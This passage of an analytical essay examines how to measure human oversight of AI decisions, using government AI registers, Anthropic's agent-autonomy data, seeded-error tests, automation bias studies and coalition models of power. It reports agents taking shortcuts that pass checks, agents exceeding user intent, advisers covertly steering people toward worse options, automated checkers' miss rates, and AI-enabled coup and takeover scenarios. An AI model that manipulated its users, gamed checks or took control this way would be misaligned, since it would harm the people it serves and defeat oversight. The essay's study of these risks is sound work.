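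The hardest question is when advice amounts to a decision. European Union law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the rule would stop applying as soon as an official clicked "approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Canada avoids the problem because its rules also cover systems that only assist the officer who makes the final decision. The US test is whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, which leaves a lot to the agency's judgement.

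An experiment could replace some of that judgement. Suppose one group of officials decides 500 benefit claims without AI, and a second group decides the same claims after seeing the AI's advice. The first group's decisions differ from the advice on 50 claims. If the second group's decisions match the advice on 45 of those 50, the advice is changing most of the decisions it could change. If they match on only five, officials are treating the advice as one opinion among several. The experiment measures the AI's influence but doesn't show whether the AI or the officials were right.

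Review is meaningful if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, set out similar conditions for overseeing AI agents. People need to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in before a mistake grows. Passi and Singh found that companies building agents tend to concentrate on ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the knowledge people need to use them well.

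Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, and a reviewer would have had to read them all to check the work. Checking only the final answer can also miss mistakes. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the group, and by luck the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work.

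### Why weights matter

Suppose AI makes 9,900 routine decisions with a weight of 1 each, such as which form to send someone, and people make 100 decisions with a weight of 1,000 each, such as whether to take a child into care. If nobody reviews the AI's decisions, unreviewed AI decisions are 99 per cent of the total by count but 9 per cent by weight (9,900 out of 109,900).

The unweighted share also barely changes when AI takes over important decisions. If AI takes over ten of the 100 weighty decisions, its share by count rises from 99 to 99.1 per cent, while its share by weight doubles from 9 to 18 per cent.

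But the choice of weights can also determine the answer. If the important decisions in the original example had a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, AI's share would be about 50 per cent. An agency that wanted a reassuring figure could pick weights that produce one, so someone else should fix them in advance. Publishing separate figures for routine, serious and life-changing decisions would also help, because readers could then apply their own weights.

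Canadian government departments must complete an impact assessment that scores each automated system's risk and bases human oversight requirements on the score (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026). Those scores could serve as rough weights when counting consequential decisions, though departments have a reason to score their own systems low.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a more formal approach. They measure the control that a person, institution or AI system exercises as

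$$\text{control} = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \phi,$$

where $\lambda$ is how many decisions it makes in a given time, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is how many people or processes each one reaches. The last factor, $\phi$, is the fraction that takes effect without anyone else substantively reversing it or being in a position to. Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 claims a day, with an impact and reach of 1 each. If officials genuinely re-examine 95 per cent of them, $\phi$ is 0.05 and the system's control is 50. If they start approving everything unread, $\phi$ rises to 1 and its control rises to 1,000. The AI has gained twenty times as much control without anyone deciding to give it more work. Shu and Wei concede that nobody has yet calibrated these quantities against real organisations, so the formula is more useful for showing what to record than for comparing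 a bank with an army.

### What do government registers show?

Several governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. The US list, one of the largest, had more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Part of that growth comes from fuller reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

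American agencies must flag their riskiest uses of AI, and which uses they flag depends on the definition. In 2024 the flag applied to systems that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration then introduced the "principal basis" test. The number of flagged uses still rose, from 351 to 445, but their share of all listed uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost the flag, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said that AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

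FedScoop counts another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. A test of whether AI is part of a decision would flag more systems, but it would also be harder to game.

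Even the flagged entries contain little about human review. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lack some of the required risk information, which includes testing, monitoring and how people can appeal. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), also lets agencies leave ordinary commercial products off the detailed list unless their use is high-impact.

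The US list leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it misses some of the most serious decisions any government makes. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the department used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AI can assist in an operation without deciding anything, but outsiders have no register they could use to check whether that was the case here.

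Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on it and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. An internal tool that sorts case files could still determine whose application an officer reads first. Das and colleagues also found that the entries describe the technology but systematically leave out the human discretion and training needed to operate it. A reader can therefore learn that a department has a system for assessing applications, but not whether anyone checks its assessments.

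The Netherlands created its algorithm register after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which algorithms helped to pick out supposed fraudsters and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people, as DutchNews.nl (2024) reports. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) found that 70 government organisations had 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the register. It also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). This growth improves transparency, but it doesn't show how fast the Dutch government is delegating decisions, because nobody can separate new systems from old ones that officials have only now listed.

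The British register has the same problem. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that it had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, after the government made reporting compulsory for central departments. It has since passed 120. Australian agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers found that many of these were hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), ADM+S's summary of their report.

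All these registers count systems instead of decisions, so a system that screens a million tax returns and one that handles 40 grants each get one entry. Governments could fix this by adding three numbers to each entry: how many decisions the system contributes to each year, how many of those decisions people review, and how many they change.

There is mostly no register of the systems that private lenders, insurers and employers use. The public tends to learn about these systems from lawsuits and journalists, and about the worst government failures from courts and inquiries. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, issued false debts to welfare recipients before it came under effective scrutiny. Such evidence can be very strong, but it is a lagging indicator because it arrives after people have been harmed.

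### How much freedom do people give AI agents?

Software companies have much better data than governments because their products record each approval. The most detailed public study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), used two sources. Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let researchers follow whole sessions. The other source was a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It covered many more kinds of work, but researchers could see each action only in isolation. Claude classified the actions because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

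At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

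Anthropic attributes the rise in both approvals and interruptions to a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also be better at spotting trouble, or may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

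The explanation is plausible, and interruptions are good evidence that people are still directing the work, but they are weaker evidence that people are catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 203 developers, found that 65 per cent intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

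Among the agents built by other companies, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. If complex tasks tend to be more consequential, weighting actions by their consequences would bring the overall figure below 73 per cent.

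Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million, and Shu and Wei point out that small risks add up. If each of these had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious loss, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 55 per cent. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results before relying on them. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

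Newer figures suggest that human approval of each action is disappearing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw, compared with 93 per cent in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic then made an automated checker the default for most individual and small-team customers, so that another AI system approves or blocks each action, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar checker that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations.

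### Is the review real?

An organisation's record that a person reviewed every case doesn't prove that anyone looked at them. There are three main ways to check whether someone did.

| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long reviewers spend on each decision | An open file doesn't mean that anyone is reading it |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the AI's decision | A low rate can mean good AI or idle reviewers |
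| Seeded-error test | How many planted errors reviewers catch | Real errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers may behave differently in a test |

Time per case is the easiest test of whether human review is meaningful, but it is more useful for ruling out meaningful review than for confirming it. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that some intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a militant before authorising a strike. Cigna and the Israeli military disputed these accounts. If the times are right, those reviews were too short to be meaningful, whatever the reviewers' skill or authority.

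Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't show how many mistakes reviewers missed. Suppose two agencies each review 10,000 AI decisions and overturn 100 of them, an override rate of 1 per cent. At the first agency, the AI made 100 mistakes and reviewers caught them all. At the second, it made 1,000 mistakes and reviewers caught a tenth of them, so 900 people received wrong decisions. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that reviewers are catching fewer of them.

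Users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code, which may mean that they approve commands without much thought or that nearly all the commands are safe. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently still exercise judgement when a decision is large enough to think about, and asking them to approve many tiny decisions may be a poor way to get that judgement.

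A seeded-error test can resolve the ambiguity because the organisers know the right answers. They plant errors among real cases without telling reviewers where they are, then count how many the reviewers catch. They must remove each planted case before it can hurt anyone.

Suppose a benefits agency reports that people review 92 per cent of its AI's decisions. Organisers plant 60 serious errors among the cases that reviewers see, and the reviewers catch 12, or 20 per cent. The share of all serious errors that the agency would catch is

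$$0.92 \times \frac{12}{60} = 0.184,$$

or about 18 per cent. The agency could truthfully advertise that people review nine decisions in ten while missing four serious errors out of five.

With only 60 planted errors, the result is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 12 to 32 per cent, which means the agency would catch between about 11 and 29 per cent of all serious errors. Even the top of that range is poor, so the sample is large enough to show that the review isn't working, but too small to show modest improvement. If reviewers caught 15 of 60 the next year, the increase could easily be luck. To measure a detection rate of 20 per cent to within five points either way, the agency would need about 250 planted errors.

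The detection rate also makes the override rate more informative. If reviewers overturn decisions only when the AI is wrong, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate. An override rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 20 per cent would mean that the AI is wrong in about 5 per cent of reviewed cases, and that reviewers miss the error in 4 per cent of them all. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so organisers should base them on mistakes the system has made. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who find a mistake every few minutes will start looking for the next one.

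Anthropic paid for a large test of this kind before changing Claude Code's default. An outside company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

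These results may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote. But these limitations do not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the testers became less attentive even though the commands were still dangerous.

People caught only six commands that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If that held generally, requiring a person to approve every action as well would add almost nothing to safety. However, Anthropic reported in the earlier post that the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

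Replacing human approval with an automated checker raises the delegated-decision share even if it prevents accidents, because the share measures how much people have stopped checking for themselves, not danger. A software team could reasonably accept a high share for routine commands if its members closely examined a random sample of the commands the checker had allowed, and planted errors to test both the checker and themselves. A team that did neither would have no independent way to notice if the checker failed.

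### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell sharply even among the most experienced radiologists, who classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell further, from 80 to 20 per cent.

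Wu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less and less attention to repeated warnings. In their own survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

Developers who carefully review AI-written code may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code alone would not catch an agent that deletes data or leaks a password, because these actions can leave no trace in the code. Only 20 per cent of all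 respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Warning people about the risks may not be enough either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent approved agents' actions without careful review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the result. The survey also relied on volunteers describing their own habits. Still, it gives organisations little reason to hope that awareness training will fix automation bias.

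Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and get less practice at recognising failure. Suppose an AI system's error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent while reviewers' detection rate fell from 80 per cent to zero. Uncaught errors would still occur in 1 per cent of cases, so the organisation could not tell from final outcomes that it had lost its ability to notice if the system suddenly got worse.

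### When nobody acts on the warning

Human review only helps if the organisation acts on the errors it catches. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggested planting errors to expose rubber-stamping, but a commenter on the post objects that such tests focus on failures that are easy to define and expect. The commenter argues that they miss institutional reasons for oversight to fail, such as managers who won't respond because they fear legal liability, or who respond too slowly to a problem that a reviewer has correctly identified.

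The objection is a good one, but organisers can extend the test to meet part of it. They can count a planted error as caught only if the organisation would have corrected the decision in time. Suppose the benefits agency's managers act on three-quarters of the errors that reviewers flag. The share of serious errors it would correct is then

$$0.92 \times 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.138,$$

or about 14 per cent. The organisers would have to let each planted case travel as far as the manager who signs it off, and stop it just before the decision took effect.

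Even an extended test would reveal little about how organisations handle the errors they are most reluctant to admit. A manager may readily correct one person's payment but resist a finding that the system has been wrong about thousands of people, because admitting it would mean paying compensation and perhaps switching the system off. Nobody can plant an error of that size, but auditors can look back at real problems that staff have reported and measure how long the organisation took to change the decisions or suspend the system.

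Those records would also show who took the blame. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for a failure they had no real power to prevent. A reviewer with two minutes per case and a manager who dislikes delays has good reason to approve the AI's decision despite any doubts. If auditors find that staff who raise problems suffer for it, they should treat the agency's low override rate as evidence that reviewers are afraid to object, rather than that the AI's decisions are good.

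## How can the concentration of decision-making power be measured?

The delegated-decision share counts every decision as made by one official or one AI system. But boards, cabinets and committees make many of the most important decisions, including whether to keep an AI system. A board member may read every paper carefully and still have no influence if the other members can always outvote them.

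*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes measuring which subgroups of a group can get the outcome they want. Moon and Boudreaux take the idea from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and count AI systems as members.

### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if the loss of any one member would leave it no longer decisive. On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any four members are decisive, but only groups of exactly three are minimal.

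Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

1. The distribution of decisive coalitions: which groups can settle which decisions.
2. The size of the minimal coalitions: how few members it takes.
3. The composition of the minimal coalitions: how many of those members are human.

They also identify three ways AI could reduce human agency. Organisations could remove people from decisions (disenfranchisement) or give AI systems decision-making power of their own (enfranchisement). AI could also shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

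To use the model, an analyst must identify who takes part in a decision and how their choices combine into a result. This is easy for a board with written voting rules and much harder for a government.

### A board of five

A five-seat board under majority rule always has ten minimal winning coalitions of three members, but the makeup of those coalitions changes as AI systems take seats.

| AI seats | Human seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
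|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but they can outvote the AI members only if all three agree. With three AI seats, the AI members have the majority and can decide everything without any human votes.

The first AI seat reduces people's power the most by this measure. It leaves them with 80 per cent of the seats but only 40 per cent of the minimal coalitions. The second AI seat leaves them with 60 per cent of the seats and 10 per cent of the coalitions. The coalition count therefore gives an earlier warning than the seat count.

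Disenfranchisement, by contrast, can shrink minimal coalitions while they remain entirely human. If the board went from five people to three and then to one, the size of every minimal coalition would fall from three to two to one, but an analyst who tracked only composition would see no change.

These counts treat every group of three as equally likely to agree. Three AI members that run on the same underlying model might vote together much more often than three from rival companies.

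### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux show that their model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Nobody outside that coalition can ever change a result.

The definition does not mention AI, so it can give odd results if analysts use it alone. If a company's founder holds 51 per cent of the votes, the company is already in the end state for every decision that takes a simple majority, because the founder is the only minimal coalition. The board with five AI seats is not in the end state, even though no human has any say, because it still has ten minimal coalitions. If all five AI members ran on one model and always agreed, it would make more sense to count them as one member, and the board would then be in the end state.

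The end state also doesn't have to be permanent. A court or a new law could limit the founder's power, and the founder will eventually die. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the version in which AI is in charge. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, but they are claims about how institutions work, which counting coalitions can't establish.

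Analysts can identify one kind of permanence from the voting rules. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies groups that use their current voting rule to decide whether to replace it. A rule is "self-maintaining" if no alternative could win such a vote. The five-seat board could face a similar problem. If removing a member takes a simple majority, three people can still vote out two AI members. But many organisations require more votes to change their rules than to do ordinary business. If removing a member takes four votes, the two AI members can block their own removal, even though people could still win every ordinary vote. Analysts should therefore count coalitions separately for votes to change the rules, because people can lose the ability to win those votes first.

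### When AI chooses the options

Now suppose the port's board has five human members and no AI seats, but an AI system prepares the list of options. All ten minimal coalitions are human, so the first table would show no problem. Four members want to train new planners in case the AI scheduler fails, but the list contains only three ways of expanding the scheduler, and the board picks one by three votes to two. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind of control would be "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

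AI might not even have to leave anything out. Suppose the board considers training planners, buying a second scheduler and doing nothing. Two members rank the options in that order. Two prefer the second scheduler, then doing nothing, then training. The fifth prefers doing nothing, then training, then the second scheduler. If members vote for what they prefer, training beats the second scheduler by 3 to 2, the second scheduler beats doing nothing by 4 to 1, and doing nothing beats training by 3 to 2. The winner depends entirely on which two options the board compares first:

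| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or second scheduler | Training | Training or nothing | Do nothing |
| Second scheduler or nothing | Second scheduler | Second scheduler or training | Train planners |
| Nothing or training | Nothing | Nothing or second scheduler | Buy second scheduler |

An AI system that set the order could get whichever result it favoured, even though people saw every option and cast every vote.

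The coalition count can include part of this if it covers the whole procedure. If an option needs a place on the AI's list as well as three votes, there are still ten minimal coalitions that can adopt it, but each now consists of the AI and three people. If any board member can add an option, three people can adopt it without the AI. That right matters little if nobody uses it, so the board should record how often members add options and how often those options win.

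AI can also influence people who see every option. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case for the option it was assigned. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

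The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the analysis behind the recommendation. In a calculation that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

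If each member of an all-human board of five independently followed an AI adviser 86 per cent of the time, the adviser's preferred option would win about 98 per cent of votes between two options. Real boards might defer much less, since directors argue with each other and the participants in the trial worked only with the agent. Still, the possibility of such deference is a good reason not to count the five members' votes as five independent judgements.

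Asking the members would not be enough to determine how much the agent influenced their decisions. Only 15 per cent of the participants mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, although 77 per cent repeated its talking points. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

People may also be satisfied with advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people chose among four options after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times, yet in the financial scenarios at least 79 per cent of participants called them helpful.

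An organisation could turn the coin-flip design into an indicator by picking decisions with two acceptable options, randomly assigning which one its AI argues for, and recording how often that option is chosen. If it were chosen half the time, the AI would have no detectable influence. The method is unsuitable where one option is clearly better, and a board would have to agree to the trial in advance. The organisation could also ask staff to list options before seeing the AI's list, then count how many of the adopted options appeared only on the staff list. A fall in that number could mean that the AI's lists had improved or that staff had run out of ideas, so the organisation would also need to compare the quality of the lists.

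### Power moving to people who command AI

Decision-making power could move from the public to a small group of people, or out of human control entirely. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that if a few companies and models dominate AI agents, a few decision-makers could in effect make choices that millions of people used to make.

The coalition metrics can distinguish these two cases. Suppose a president who wants to close parliament by force needs the cooperation of at least six of the army's ten brigade commanders. There are 210 minimal coalitions, each made up of the president and six commanders. The president then replaces the brigades with autonomous weapons that obey only the president. The weapons do not count as members because they cannot refuse, so one minimal coalition is left, consisting of the president alone. Its composition is still 100 per cent human,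 so only the other two metrics, the size and number of minimal coalitions, would give any warning.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a president might need to automate and control only part of the armed forces to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening. It adds that exclusive access to advanced AI would help with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

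Most of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs may not be mentioned in law. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that AI could give governments and elites more power while making them less dependent on everyone else, through better surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and autonomous armed forces. The coalition a government needs in practice could shrink from millions of workers, taxpayers and soldiers to a few hundred officials without any change to the country's constitution.

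Both kinds of concentration threaten what *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) calls collective self-governance, people's capacity to decide together how to govern their community. If AI holds the power, nobody can overrule it. A small group that commands the AI can switch it off, but the public cannot force the group to do so. A ruler who depends on AI to stay in power has a strong reason to keep it running even after it becomes dangerous.

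*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* suggests that power concentrated in AI may be worse than other kinds of concentrated power, because voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, and because people may not know what AI agents did or why. The first reason assumes that elections still work. Voters might find it as hard to remove a president with an army of loyal machines as to remove the machines themselves from power. Human and AI power can also merge, since a ruler who sees only the options AI provides may not really control it.

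People can also lose decision-making power without anyone else gaining it. The forum post *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* contrasts a narrow group seizing control with competitive erosion, in which each organisation hands over more to AI to keep up with its rivals. Ten AI companies could all have human boards and still be unable to slow down, because none will stop unless the other nine do. The smallest coalition able to bring about a halt would then be all ten companies, and any one of them could block it. A measure that counts coalitions within each company separately would miss this dependence between companies.

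### Ministries, companies and military commands

To apply these measures, an auditor has to choose a decision, list every person and AI system it depends on, and work out which groups of them are enough to make it. The records needed differ between institutions, and every institution has forms of influence that leave no record.

| Institution | Example decision | Records needed | Influence the records would miss |
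|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Whether to renew a benefits algorithm | Delegated powers, signatures, every draft of the options paper | An adviser whose view the minister always accepts |
| Company | Whether to let AI agents control purchasing | Share register, board minutes, spending limits for staff and agents | A founder whom the directors never oppose |
| Military command | Whether to approve a strike | Rules on who may approve, orders, options that AI generated and discarded | Officers who fear the consequences of refusing |

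Early drafts are probably more useful than the final signature for measuring who holds decision-making power in a ministry. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that humans often enter government decisions only at the end, when they review outputs shaped by earlier objectives and constraints. If a contractor told the benefits algorithm to minimise overpayments, the contractor helped decide who gets money and should be counted as a decision-maker. An auditor who saw only the minister's signature would rate this ministry the same as one whose officials wrote every option themselves.

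Company law makes formal power easier to trace by requiring records of who owns the shares and how many votes they carry. But a board may meet only a few times a year, while the company's AI agents make decisions every minute. Shu and Wei propose measuring control by multiplying the number of decisions by their impact and reach. Suppose the board takes four decisions a year, each with an impact of 50,000, and an AI purchasing agent places 730,000 unreviewed orders with an impact of 1 each. If reach is 1 for both, the board scores 200,000 and the agent 730,000. Shu and Wei call the highest-scoring participant the "sovereignty node", and consider control to have passed to AI if that participant is an AI system with authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

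The coalition count leads to the opposite conclusion, because three directors could vote to switch the agent off. It is the more accurate measure as long as that vote would work. If the company could no longer buy anything without the agent, the directors would have no real choice but to keep it on, even with enough votes to switch it off, and Shu and Wei's measure would be more accurate.

Agenda control matters more in military commands, where a single commander can often formally decide alone. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military AI, describes agents that would run millions of simulations and give commanders options fast enough for combat. No commander can compare millions of plans in a few minutes, so the software would have to choose which ones to show. An auditor would need a log of the plans the software rejected and why. Armed forces would almost certainly keep that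 log secret, but an independent inspector with security clearance could check a sample.

Voting records can reveal some informal influence. If two directors have voted the same way in all 60 contested votes, it may be reasonable to count them as one member. But they might just agree with each other, and a director who defers to someone before the meeting may never contest a vote. Coalition measures are therefore much better evidence that people have lost formal power than that they still have real power.

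### Should the law require human participation?

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition may not be enough to preserve the option to regain control. Suppose the five-seat board has three AI members and needs four votes for any decision. The AI members can't act without a person's vote, but the two people would need two AI votes to switch off a dangerous system. A better rule would ensure that people can always decide to stop a system without any AI system's agreement.

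Such a rule could treat stopping differently from restarting. If all five board members were human and any one of them could suspend an AI system, but restarting it took three votes, the board would have five minimal coalitions of one person for stopping and ten of three people for restarting. Concentrated power would be useful for stopping, because one person can act faster than a majority and the plan wouldn't depend on any particular person being awake. But a single mistaken or malicious member could interrupt an essential service, so the rule would work best where the service could run without AI for a while.

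Shu and Wei propose stricter limits. AI would have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and it could expand its powers only very slowly without outside approval. They present a theorem stating that under these conditions a human institution always keeps the most control. The proof shows why the limits would restrain AI, but it assumes that AI's maximum control would then be lower than that of the strongest human institution. The limits also don't prevent agenda control, since an AI system with no authority can still write the list of options that people choose from.

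Human participation thresholds also have a drawback. Companies and armies that wait for people to decide may lose to rivals that don't, so if only some of them followed a threshold, competition would put pressure on them to abandon it.

### Testing whether people could take decisions back

RAND's proposal for testing reversibility is more useful because it addresses what would happen if people tried to regain control. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and working methods of deliberation.

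A board could run such a test for a month every year, with no AI members, no AI-written options and no AI advice. Suppose it normally settles 20 matters a month. In the first test it settles 16, and outside experts judge the decisions about as good as usual. Five years later it settles six, because nobody on the staff can prepare a budget any more. The board has lost most of its ability to govern without AI, but the coalition metrics have not changed because it has had the same five human members throughout.

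The test should include rehearsing the formal steps for removing an AI system from its role, such as finding the clause that allows removal, calling a meeting and counting the votes required. A board might discover that its contract with the supplier requires a year's notice, or that only a parent company abroad can cancel it.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. Override rates are hard to interpret, but the number of tasks is fairly easy to record and could reveal a steady, unplanned expansion of the system's authority.

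In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. An audit of the model alone would be hard to interpret, because the same model could take minutes for one board and draft the options another chooses from. The audits would need to test models in particular roles, then check which roles organisations had given them.

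## Can the indicators be trusted when AI gathers the data?

Most of the indicators proposed so far rely on survey answers, incident reports and internal records, all of which AI now helps to write, sort and summarise. An auditor counting the tasks an organisation has handed to AI may well use AI to do the counting. If AI makes mistakes in any of this work, people could lose the ability to notice a problem while every published figure looks normal.

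### From an accident to a statistic

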